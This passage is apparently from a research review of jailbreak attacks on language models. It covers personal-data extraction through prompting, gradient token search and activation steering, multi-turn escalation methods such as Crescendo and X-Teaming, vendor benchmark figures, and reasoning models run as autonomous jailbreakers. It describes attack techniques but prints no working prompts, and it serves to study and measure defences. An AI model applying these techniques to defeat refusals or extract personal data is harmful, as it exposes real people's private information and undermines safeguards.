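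Attackers can also use the addresses they extract to find more. In another experiment, Nakka and colleagues added each correctly extracted address to the attacker's examples and repeated the attack. Over ten rounds, the average success rate rose from between 4% and 7%, depending on the wording, to between 8% and 10.5%. To do this, an attacker must be able to tell which addresses are right, for instance by writing to them.

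Neither GPT-J nor Pythia had refusal training, so the *PII-Scope* results are about what a model's weights contain. A chat model might refuse to reveal much of that information. Nakka and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study and say that an attacker would first have to jailbreak such a model.

### When a jailbreak produces invented answers

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *PIG*, tested jailbreaks on four small chat models with refusal training. Their own method, also called PIG, places made-up questions and answers about other people before the real question. It then uses the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the output, to replace tokens in those examples until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

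That goal doesn't require the answer to be true, because the attacker doesn't know the real address. In the tests on Enron emails, when the question came without examples of real contacts, PIG made all four models produce something that looked like an email address in every reply, but none of the addresses was correct. Of the seven other attacks the team tried in this setting, only one found any correct addresses, scoring 0.5% on one model.

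With five examples of real contacts, the picture changed.

| Model | Correct addresses, direct prompt with five examples | Correct addresses, PIG without examples | Correct addresses, PIG with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.5% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% | 47.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 47.0% | 0% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.5% | 0% | 41.0% |

Wang and colleagues present this as extraction of training data. But PIG had already removed nearly all refusals without any examples, so the increase from zero came from the examples. The examples may have helped the models recall addresses or shown the models which pattern to follow. Wang and colleagues didn't test a guessing rule on the same names. Huang and colleagues made that comparison in 2022, with examples from the target's own domain, and the rule beat their model.

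In a separate test, the team put invented personal data, such as bank account numbers, into the instructions at the start of the conversation and asked the models to reveal it. PIG succeeded in 97.1% of cases with GPT-4o and 85.7% with Claude 3.5. An added instruction to protect privacy cut these figures to 77.1% and 31.4%. The models only had to copy the data from the conversation, so these figures don't measure memorisation. Overcoming a refusal was enough to expose this data, whereas in the Enron test a model also had to have learned an address in order to recall it.

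On the other hand, counting refusals can also make a model seem safer than it is. With the privacy instruction in place, an automatic classifier labelled 94.3% of Llama 2's replies as refusals, yet 91.4% contained the secret. In one printed example, the model gives the requested data, then apologises at length and says it can't share it.

In *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*, Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of what a jailbroken model discloses is true. They compiled a list of 863 public figures whose sexual orientation is publicly known and asked open models for each person's orientation. When asked a plain question, seven models answered for between 1.5% and 84% of the people, depending on the model.

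The team then took three of these models and changed their internal calculations instead of the prompt, which requires access to the weights. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether it was about to refuse. Each probe looked at one attention head, a small component that passes information between tokens. For the heads with the most accurate probes, they shifted the activity *a* along the direction *w* that the probe had learned:

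$$a \leftarrow a+\alpha w$$

A negative α moved the model away from refusal. They tried 66 combinations of α and the number of heads on every person for whom the model had given no answer.

| Model | People without an answer at first | Answer given at least once | Judged true at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 769 | 628 (81.6%) | 505 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 301 | 289 (96.0%) | 260 |
| GLM-4 9B | 264 | 212 (80.3%) | 146 |

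Nakka and colleagues gave each question and answer to another model, GPT-4o-mini, to label the answer as factual or hallucinated. It labelled between 69% and 90% of the disclosures as factual, depending on which model had made them. The researchers recognised that a language model's knowledge is an unreliable check, so they also verified answers by hand, but stopped once they had found ten true ones for each model.

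Ten confirmed cases per model prove that true disclosures occur, but they don't show how often GPT-4o-mini was wrong, because the team doesn't report how many answers it checked to find them. The automatic figures probably overstate how much the models remembered. Sexual orientation has few possible values, so a guess will often be right, and a person counted as a success if any one of up to 66 answers was judged true. Some of the verified answers also named the person's partner, which is much better evidence of memory because it is far harder to guess. However, public figures whose private lives have been in the news are the people a model is most likely to remember.

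The invented answers are a problem in themselves. For 123 people, Llama 2 gave answers about their sexual orientation that GPT-4o-mini never judged to be true. A reader can't tell such an answer from a real disclosure, and it can do as much damage. An invented email address can also belong to a real person, who then receives messages meant for someone else.

### Planting data in a model

The clearest way to know what a model could have memorised is to train it on the data yourself. Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller collection of text for a particular job. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on the Enron emails, and the name-only result with 256 queries rose from 14.0% to 58.1%. But GPT-J had already been trained on those emails, so fine-tuning may partly have made older memories easier to reach.

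Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, avoided this problem by using invented people. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and had a language model extend each one into a longer conversation in which the user needs help with a task involving personal data, such as editing an email to a doctor. The names, addresses and birth dates were synthetic, so no model could have seen them before. The setup imitates a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on its customers' conversations.

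The attacker in their study knows a person's name and sometimes more, such as a summary of the medical problem. The attacker also sees the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens, which ordinary chatbot users don't. The attack searches for likely ways to complete a sentence about the person. For birth dates and cities it also corrects for answers that are likely for anybody. It scores a candidate answer *C* by how much more probable it becomes when the prompt contains the target's details:

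$$s(C)=\log \Pr(C\mid \text{prompt about the target})-\log \Pr(C\mid \text{prompt about nobody})$$

A large city such as Chicago is a likely answer for any American, so its score rises only if the person's name makes it even more likely. Furukawa and Oprea also dropped New York and Los Angeles from the city test because the model gave those answers for almost everyone even before fine-tuning.

Their most important check was to run the same attack on each model before fine-tuning. The original model had never seen the data, so anything it got right must have been a guess. The table gives the share of people for whom the right answer was among the attacker's top 50 candidates when the attacker knew only the person's name.

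| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical: email | 7.88% | 15.85% | 7.97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical: city | 11.08% | 15.74% | 4.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, legal: email | 6.12% | 14.88% | 8.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, legal: city | 30.38% | 35.95% | 5.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, medical: email | 5.45% | 13.18% | 7.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, medical: city | 2.91% | 8.09% | 5.18 |

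The legal city result shows why the subtraction matters. The original model reached 30% without having seen any of the data, so fine-tuning accounts for less than six points of the 36% that would otherwise look like the worst leak in the table. About half of the successes with email addresses were also guesses, which is unsurprising because the addresses depend strongly on the name. The rest came from memory. After fine-tuning, the right email address was among the top 50 candidates for about one person in 12 who would otherwise have been missed or matched only by luck.

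With only five candidates instead of 50, the increase for medical email addresses was about two percentage points on Qwen and 1.4 on Gemini. The rate for birth dates, which no rule can predict from a name, was 0.2% to 0.4% even with 50 candidates. It reached 2.56% in the medical data when the attacker had the person's entire record with the personal data blanked out.

The effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on model size. When the attacker had a summary of the person's problem and five candidates, fine-tuning added nothing to the email result for a Qwen model with three billion weights, 4.8 points for one with seven billion, and 13.8 points for one with 14 billion. Commercial chatbots are usually larger than these models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only commercial model in the study, leaked no more than the seven-billion Qwen model under a restricted version of the attack.

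Zhu and Tran (2025), in *GEP*, inserted 1,000 pairs of invented names and symptoms into the training conversations of a much smaller medical chatbot. Asking about each name in the exact wording of the inserted sentences recovered almost nothing. Using gradients to search for better wording recovered 40 to 60 times as much, and up to 4.53% when the data appeared in varied, natural sentences. This supports the older finding that a failed prompt doesn't prove the data is gone from the model. For the inserted sentences, however, the search stops as soon as the right symptom appears in an output, and a common symptom may appear by chance if the search runs long enough.

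### What a convincing test needs

A test meant to show memorisation should include a rule that guesses without any memory of the data. The rule should get everything the attacker has, including the employer, the domain and any example contacts, and as many tries as the model. The researchers should then report how the model did on the people for whom the rule fails. This would have taken Li and colleagues very little work, since they already had the 88 names and addresses.

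The test should also include people who are absent from the training data but otherwise similar. In the imaginary firm, these could be staff who joined after the developer collected the training text. If the model gets 75% right for both old and new staff, it is guessing. If it gets 85% for the old and 75% for the new, the ten-point difference probably comes from memory. Both groups need the same address format. Otherwise the effect of rare names will be confused with that of irregular addresses, as in the 2023 results. Nobody outside the company knows exactly what a commercial model was trained on, so researchers have to rely on recent arrivals or, as Furukawa and Oprea did, on planted data.

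Finally, someone has to check the answers against the truth, as the 100% and 0% in the PIG experiment show. If checking them all by hand would take too long, a random sample would do, provided the researchers report the false answers along with the true ones.

Furukawa and Oprea come closest to meeting these conditions. They know every correct answer, and they can use the original model, which has never seen the data, as a baseline for guessing. Their main experiment can therefore measure memory, which the 2023 experiment couldn't. But unlike the 2023 experiment, it doesn't test a jailbreak, because the model is only completing sentences and the attacker doesn't have to overcome a refusal.

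## How do attacks spread over several turns get past refusals, and do the extra turns matter?

A multi-turn attack gives the model a chance to refuse at every turn, unlike the 2023 attack on ChatGPT, which relied on an invented reply. Multi-turn attacks still work far more often than plain requests. Researchers disagree about how much of this success comes from the conversation itself and how much from the extra tries the attacker gets.

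Nearly all the experiments use standard lists of forbidden requests, such as writing malware or hate speech, so their success rates measure how often attacks get past refusals, not how often they expose real personal data.

### The general form of the attack

In *SoK*, which reviews 45 multi-turn methods, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues describe them all as versions of one loop. The attacker has a goal *T*, such as getting a particular forbidden text. At turn *t* the attacker writes a message *q*, using the history *H* of the conversation so far and a current strategy *σ*. The target model *V* then produces a reply *r* from the message and the history, without access to the goal or the strategy. For an attack that uses a single conversation, the loop is

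$$q_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid T,H_{t-1},\sigma_t),\qquad r_t\sim V(\cdot\mid q_t,H_{t-1}),\qquad H_t=H_{t-1}\cup\{(q_t,r_t)\}$$

Here π is the attacker's method of choosing messages, and the symbol ∼ means that the choice is partly random. The last expression adds the new message and reply to the history. A judge *J*, usually another language model, then scores how well the reply meets the goal. The attack succeeds if the score reaches a threshold τ at any turn up to the limit *N*:

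$$J(r_t,T)\ge\tau\quad\text{for some } t\le N$$

An attack counts as successful if any one reply scores high enough, so allowing more turns or lowering the threshold can raise the measured success rate of a given attack but never reduce it. In their own experiments, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues had GPT-4o score replies from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as success. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, also used GPT-4o and a five-point scale, but counted only a 5.

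### The main families

Some attackers begin with harmless questions on a related topic and move towards the forbidden request in small steps. In Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan published in 2024, each message builds on the model's previous reply, so the model supplies much of the material that leads up to the final request. Foot-in-the-Door, another attack of this kind, is named after the persuasion technique of getting someone to agree to something small before asking for something bigger.

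Other attackers revise their approach after a refusal. GOAT and X-Teaming both use language models to run the attack and change the plan based on the target's replies. GOAT uses one attacking model, while X-Teaming divides the planning, writing, checking and rewriting among several.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tested how much this kind of adaptation helps by building three versions of X-Teaming, each with seven turns and the same number of retries. The first followed a single fixed plan and succeeded on 54% of requests to GPT-4o. The second chose from a pool of plans by their past scores and succeeded on 64%. In the third, a language model read the whole conversation before choosing from the pool, and the success rate rose to 82%. The rise from 64% to 82% is the better evidence that reading the replies helps, because both of those versions had a pool of plans.

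Tempest explores several conversations at once as branches of a tree, using partial compliance in one branch to guide the others. Each branch is both a longer conversation and another attempt, so it is hard to tell whether a success came from the added turns or the added attempt. Other methods split a goal across separate sessions so that no single session contains all of it.

Many methods belong to more than one family. Crescendo, for example, escalates gradually but also adapts to what the model has just said.

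### Why earlier turns change later answers

The model processes the whole conversation at every turn, so an attacker can ask for something forbidden in a harmlessly worded message. For example, the meaning of "how did they do that?" depends on the earlier messages. A request that would look suspicious on its own may also look like a natural continuation of a legitimate discussion.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for this effect inside Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, and a version hardened with "circuit breakers". Circuit breakers are extra training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. The team trained classifiers, on single-message exchanges only, to tell harmful from harmless replies by that internal activity. On new single-message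 exchanges, the classifiers were right more than 99% of the time.

The team then took five successful Crescendo attacks and fed each model the final, forbidden reply from each attack, unchanged, with varying amounts of the conversation before it. As the team included more turns, the classifiers generally labelled less of the reply as harmful, and the biggest drop usually came with the first extra turn. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the conversation keeps the model's activity in a region it normally occupies when answering harmless requests. The sample is small, and they acknowledge that the classifiers may have reacted to some other difference between conversations and single exchanges.

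Another explanation is that the model tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers. A language model predicts likely text, and someone who has been answering questions on a subject will probably answer the next one. The same tendency works against the attacker after a refusal. When Li, Zhang and colleagues inserted refusals at different points in a conversation and kept the final request the same, the model complied less often wherever the refusals appeared. Refusals near the end had one of the strongest effects.

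Whether an attack can recover from an early refusal depends on the model. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, while attacks on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b rarely could.

It seems to matter little whether the model wrote the earlier replies. When Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted a whole Crescendo conversation into a single user message, the classifiers gave nearly identical results and the attack generally still worked. When they blocked the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier replies, the classifiers rated it more harmful in some attacks and about the same in others. So it is misleading to compare the model to a person who wants to appear consistent. The model responds to the text it is given, which also explains why Russinovich and Salem could get forbidden content with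 an invented assistant message.

A third explanation is that developers have mostly trained and tested refusals on single messages. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* (2024) reports that people attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated single-turn attacks had reportedly beaten less than 10% of the time. In their developers' tests, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%, but when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an automated version of Crescendo, it succeeded in 54.2% of attempts on the model with circuit breakers and 64.2% on the original.

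Both comparisons change more than the number of turns. One compares human attackers with automated ones, and in the other, the automated Crescendo could take up to ten turns and go back and try again up to ten times. Still, a defence that stops nearly all single-turn attacks but barely reduces Crescendo's success has failed to generalise.

Adding some conversations to the training data may not be enough either. In *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking*, Nihal, Wen and colleagues (2026) attacked twelve models with five conversation patterns. The models had different weaknesses, and defending a model against one pattern did not protect it against the others.

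### What changes inside the model

Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. The model tends to refuse when its activity points strongly along this direction, and suppressing activity along it stops the refusals. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured activity along this direction in Llama-3-8B during attacks with their STAR method, which gives the model a professional role and softens the wording of the request before the conversation develops.

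| Point in the attack | Strength of the refusal signal in the final layer |
|---|---|
| Original request, asked directly | 2.35 |
| After the first turn | 0.13 |
| After the second turn | 0.08 |
| After the third turn | −0.008 |

The refusal signal falls at every turn, but about 94% of the fall comes at the first. This is poor support for the idea that a long conversation slowly wears down refusals. Li, Zhang and colleagues say the boundary does not need to erode gradually, because the opening role can carry the model across it in a single step. They also point out that ordinary technical discussions and creative writing produce a weak refusal signal, so a weak signal isn't proof of an attack.

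Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, looked for signs of harmfulness instead of refusal. They studied three open models under Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorAttack. For each model, they calculated the average difference in internal activity between harmful and harmless conversations, then tested how well that difference separated the two at early, middle and late turns. Separation generally improved as the attack went on. It was best when the model had the full conversation in context, and usually got worse when they removed the history or compressed it into one message.

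Bullwinkel and colleagues found that harmful replies looked more harmless as the conversation grew, which seems to contradict this result, but the two teams measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's reply, using classifiers trained on single exchanges. Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the attacker's message, and their clearest results came from a measure derived from multi-turn attacks. Both findings can be true if the model's activity contains information about harm that a detector built from single messages misses.

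Husieva and Alvarez also found that the harmfulness signal was only weakly aligned with a signal that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones, which they use as a stand-in for refusal. They suggest that multi-turn attacks succeed without hiding the harm from the model. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether changing either signal changed the model's behaviour. They also suggest a simpler explanation for the improved separation, that attackers' later messages are more explicit.

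### Gradual escalation against repeated requests

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the conversation matters. They tried each of 100 forbidden requests on four models in three ways: asking once, repeating the request with slight rewording after each refusal, up to ten times, and using Foot-in-the-Door, also with a limit of ten turns.

| Target model | One direct request | Repeated requests | Gradual escalation |
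|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added two to six percentage points, and escalation added at least 39. The two kinds of conversation had a similar number of turns, so length alone can't explain the difference, and what the attacker says clearly matters.

However, the experiment doesn't rule out that an attacker could succeed by starting a new session, where the earlier refusals would be gone. The repeated requests were all in one conversation, so every refusal stayed in the history, and each refusal makes the next more likely.

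A short calculation shows how much this could matter. If each fresh attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With GPT-4o's 12% and ten attempts, this comes to 72%, almost the same as the 71% from escalation. For Llama-3.3-70B, it comes to 40%, compared with 44% from escalation. These figures are the best case for fresh attempts because they assume that every request on the list is equally likely to get through. The model probably refuses some requests every time and often answers others, in which case repetition gains much less. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues didn't test fresh attempts, so we can't determine how much less from their results.

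In the 2023 test on ChatGPT, generating five separate replies instead of one roughly doubled the number of frequent Enron addresses that the role-play jailbreak produced, without lengthening the conversation.

Li, Zhang and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison, in a test of STAR on Llama-3-8B. The complete method succeeded on 94% of requests. When they removed the history, so that each message was sent separately, the rate fell to roughly 70%. The attack kept about three-quarters of its success rate, so their conclusion that the failures fundamentally rely on accumulated history is too strong. However, the separate messages still had the role and the milder wording, which made them much better attempts than a plain request.

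Removing STAR's retries instead of its history reduced its success to roughly 75%, nearly as large a loss. The two causes overlap here too, because without retries more refusals stayed in the conversation. STAR also replaces refusals in the history with harmless invented replies. Someone typing into an ordinary chatbot can't do that, so the 94% success rate doesn't describe a purely conversational attack.

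### Does the order of the questions matter?

In a second experiment, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues kept the number of turns the same and changed the order of the questions leading up to the forbidden request. They used 50 forbidden requests and a set of preparatory questions that an earlier team had graded by how malicious they were. The questions became steadily more malicious, stayed mild, or came in a mixed order.

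| Target model | Steadily rising | Mild throughout | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |

In the table, rising order ties for strongest on three models, although Li, Wulianghai and colleagues say it was the strongest on all of them. Repeating mild questions worked just as well on both Vicuna models, and a mixed order worked just as well on Mistral. These are old models with weak refusals, and almost any friendly lead-up seems to have been enough to get the Vicunas to comply.

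Rising order had a large advantage over both alternatives only on Llama-3. On Gemma-2-9B, it clearly beat mild questions but led the mixed order by only three requests out of 50. The evidence in this experiment that careful escalation matters therefore comes mainly from one model, although that model was among the harder ones to attack.

The Vicuna results also show that a bad order can make an attack less successful than no escalation. The mixed order lowered their success rates to about a quarter. An early malicious question may have caused a refusal that affected the rest of the conversation, but the experiment doesn't test this.

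The pace of escalation also mattered. The team compared seven ways of reaching the same final level in four steps. On Llama-3, the final success rate ranged from 20% to 96%, and the number of exchanges needed ranged from 130 to 625. Some of that range is chance, since each condition had 50 requests. No single pace was best for every model, and an attacker wouldn't know in advance which one suits a given model. A steady pace had the highest average success rate across the seven models, at 90%.

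### Removing turns from attacks that worked

If every turn contributes, removing one should make a successful attack fail. He et al. removed one earlier exchange at a time from successful attacks, kept the attacker's last message, and had the model reply again. In 47.1% of cases the new reply was safe, so they classed the missing turn as critical. In the other 52.9% the attack still worked.

Some turns may have been labeled "critical" by chance, since a model can give different replies to the same full history. A turn that is unnecessary on its own may still contribute to the attack. If two turns establish the same harmless context, the attack still works when either one is removed but may fail when both are.

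Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed whole stretches of conversation. They kept only the attacker's last *k* messages, sent them unchanged in a new session, and let the target model write new replies. If the original attack had reached a score *v*, they looked for the smallest *k* whose new score was at least as good, allowing for a small tolerance ε:

$$H_{\text{eff}}=\min\{k:\tilde v_k\ge v-\varepsilon\}$$

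They call this number the effective horizon. It was about half the length of the original conversation in attacks by X-Teaming and TROJail, a method that trains its attacking model by trial and error. The last message alone was enough in about 54% of X-Teaming's successful two-turn attacks and 64% of TROJail's. Across X-Teaming's 111 successful five-turn attacks in a larger test, the effective horizon averaged 51% of the messages, or just over two and a half.

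Many multi-turn attacks are therefore longer than they need to be. But attacks of two or three messages are still multi-turn, and for most of the longer attacks a single message was not enough. The method may also understate how many messages are needed. Each shortened version gets its own random reply, and the team records the shortest version that works, so testing more versions raises the chance that a short one succeeds by luck. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating each replay to get more reliable estimates.

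They also note that the removed messages may have helped the attacker. An attacker may need the first three replies to work out what to ask in the fourth message, even if the fourth then works without them. Their results show how much conversation the target model needs once somebody has found the right messages, but not how many turns it takes to find them.

*M2S* (2025) converted multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts. The single prompts often worked as well as the original conversations, and on many models they worked better. This is strong evidence that separate turns aren't essential for getting past a refusal. But because the prompts were made from existing multi-turn attacks, they could use everything that had made those attacks work.

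*MultiBreak* (2026) seems to support the opposite view. With one attempt at each request, multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-turn attacks with the same aims, and success increased with the number of turns. However, a different program wrote the single-turn prompts, so they may have been worse. The single prompts in *M2S* came directly from the conversations they were compared with.

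A longer conversation history can make an attack less likely to succeed. Wei and colleagues took X-Teaming attacks that had failed after five turns and gave each another five. Continuing from the whole failed conversation raised the overall success rate by an average of 8.8 points across six models. Going back to the most promising point raised it by 10.5 points with the full history to that point, and by 17.4 points with only the messages needed to reach it. Most of the improvement over continuing the whole conversation therefore came from leaving out unnecessary messages. However, finding the shorter version takes extra queries, which could account for some of the gain.

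### How much depends on the budget and the judge

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, compared five multi-turn attacks. They first ran each attack much as its inventors had, with up to 50 messages and its own judge. Then they limited all five to ten messages, with at most three retries per turn and no starting over. They also counted how many successes three different judges agreed on. These are the results for GPT-4o on 159 forbidden requests.

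| Attack | Up to 50 messages, own judge | Ten messages, own judge | Up to 50 messages, three judges | Ten messages, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

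The success rate of ActorBreaker, which can switch between several lines of approach, fell by more than half when it had fewer messages. X-Teaming's rate also fell considerably. Many of the successes reported for these two attacks depended on being able to keep trying. Crescendo's success rate did not fall, and with ten messages and three judges it was the highest of the five. This is the strongest evidence here that a well-directed conversation can work without many attempts.

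More runs still help, even when they repeat the same strategy. In another test, Zhang and colleagues compared Crescendo's and X-Teaming's ways of writing messages under the same rules for retrying and stopping. X-Teaming followed a different prepared strategy each run, while Crescendo repeated one strategy with random variation in the wording. Crescendo improved faster at first, but after enough runs the two reached similar success rates.

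Foot-in-the-Door fell from 86.8% to 17.6% entirely because of the judges, not the number of messages. This casts some doubt on the comparison by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, who used the same attack to represent gradual escalation. They applied one judge to all three conditions, and it wasn't the lenient one Foot-in-the-Door's inventors used. But an attack that proceeds in small steps can end with a reply that is only partly what the attacker wanted, whereas a model tends either to answer a direct request or to refuse it. A judge that accepts partial replies will therefore favour escalation. The 71% for GPT-4o may be too high, although Crescendo's 67.3% under stricter judging suggests that escalation is effective.

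Replies are harder to judge when the attacker wants personal data. If the goal is malware or abusive text, the judge can score how close each reply comes to it, and the attacker can use that score to choose the next message. But a wrong email address looks just like a right one. Without an outside check, the attacker can steer the model away from refusing but not towards correct data, and can't tell when to stop.

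## How often do multi-turn attacks succeed against recent models?

The largest recent comparison comes from Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports tests of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Outsiders can use closed models through a programming interface but can't download them. The total counts Grok 4.1 Fast twice because it was tested both with and without reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before it answers.

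The team sent each model 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090 across all models. It also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, using an attacker that could adapt to the model's replies. These attacks used five main strategies, including gradual escalation, role-play and splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts.

Multi-turn attacks succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model, compared with between 2.19% and 64.91% for single prompts. The table shows nine of the 15 results.

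| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look about equally safe on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. As Conley and Chang point out, a company choosing between the two from single-turn scores would miss this difference. GPT-5.4 was also more vulnerable than its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, against which only about 12% of multi-turn attacks succeeded.

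Turning on reasoning roughly halved the multi-turn success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast, from 88.30% to 43.47%. This is the study's cleanest comparison because the model and the test stayed the same, but it covers only one model, so it doesn't show that reasoning protects models in general.

By contrast, Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversation than on single prompts. This probably reflects differences between the two tests rather than any protection from the extra turns. An attacker who can hold a conversation can always open with the best single prompt, so a capable attacker should do at least as well with more turns. The conversations may have had other aims, or the attacker may not have used the tricks that worked in single prompts. Conley and Chang don't report giving any model the same requests in both formats, so the gap between the two columns doesn't measure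 the effect of extra turns for any of the models.

Attack success depended much more on the model than on the strategy. Averaged across models, success rates ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

### Limits of the Cisco figures

Conley and Chang chose some prompts because they had worked before, and included deliberately difficult ones on subjects such as violence and self-harm. They warn that their success rates describe the test set, not how often models fail in ordinary use. They also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would have, which might have stopped some of the attacks.

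The labels for success and failure came from Cisco's existing testing process. Conley and Chang did not recheck them, and they don't explain how much of the labelling was done by people and how much by software.

If the attacks were divided evenly, each model faced about 466, which gives Claude Opus 4.5's rate a margin of error of about three percentage points. Nova 2 Lite's lead over it could therefore be due to chance. The results for particular subjects are much less reliable because most models faced only five attacks per subject, so their scores on each subject could only be multiples of 20%.

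Cisco also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In its announcement, it argues that protection has to move outside the model, to monitoring and filters, and then names its product, Cisco AI Defense. Conley and Chang are open about most of the weaknesses of their data, but nobody outside Cisco can check the prompts. The five developers did not immediately respond when Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, asked them for comment.

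### Open-weight models

Six months earlier, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts and also held conversations of five to ten turns, using the same five strategies to pursue 96 harmful aims. On average, single prompts succeeded 13.11% of the time and multi-turn attacks 64.21%.

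All eight models were more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks than to single prompts. Multi-turn success rates ranged from 25.86% against Google's Gemma 3 1B to 92.78% against Mistral Large 2. The abstract describes a 2- to 10-fold increase, but the increases in the study's figures range from 1.7-fold for Gemma to 8.5-fold for Microsoft's Phi-4.

Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's result to Google's emphasis on safety, but it could instead be due to the model's size. The version they tested has only one billion weights, compared with 70 billion for the Llama model in the same study, and may be too weak to produce much of what the attacker wants. They didn't test a larger Gemma, which would have helped show which explanation is right.

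Chang and colleagues' scoring is also a concern. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo both to write the attacker's messages and to judge whether those messages had worked. The model, from the family behind ChatGPT at the time of the 2023 attack, was old by November 2025, and they report no comparison of its judgments with human ones. They do acknowledge that their results may include false positives and false negatives.

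It isn't clear what the percentages measure. Chang and colleagues report 499 conversations across all the models, which would be about 12 for each combination of model and strategy. Twelve conversations can't produce rates such as the 94.78% they report for one strategy against Mistral Large 2. Either they ran 499 conversations for each model, or the rates are percentages of something smaller than a conversation.

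Cisco's claim that the pattern it found in open models also holds in closed ones is only partly true. The three Nova models showed the opposite pattern, and the median multi-turn success rate in the closed-model study was 16.20%, far below the average for the open models. Changes in the test may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but the difference does not support the idea that all current models are about equally vulnerable to multi-turn attacks.

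### Reasoning models as attackers

Multi-turn attacks used to require either a skilled person or purpose-built software. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026, *Nature Communications*) tested whether an ordinary reasoning model could carry out such attacks instead. The researchers gave four reasoning models written instructions to jailbreak nine other models, then let the four plan and hold the conversations themselves.

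The test covered 70 harmful requests and sent 25,200 messages to the target models in ten-turn conversations. Three language models scored every reply from 0 to 5, with 5 for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97.14%, which is the share of requests that succeeded (68 of 70), not the share of conversations. Each request was tried in 36 ten-turn conversations, one for every pairing of attacker and target, and counted as a success if any of the 360 replies got a top score.

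The rates for individual targets are more informative, although each still combines results from four attackers. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests, GPT-4o to 61.43%, and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86% (two requests). The rates are much lower when counted per reply. Only 7.89% of replies got the top score even for cybercrime, the subject where attacks succeeded most often.

Success also varied widely by attacker, with DeepSeek-R1 obtaining a top score on 90% of the requests and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its plans to the target, and sometimes stopped acting as the attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

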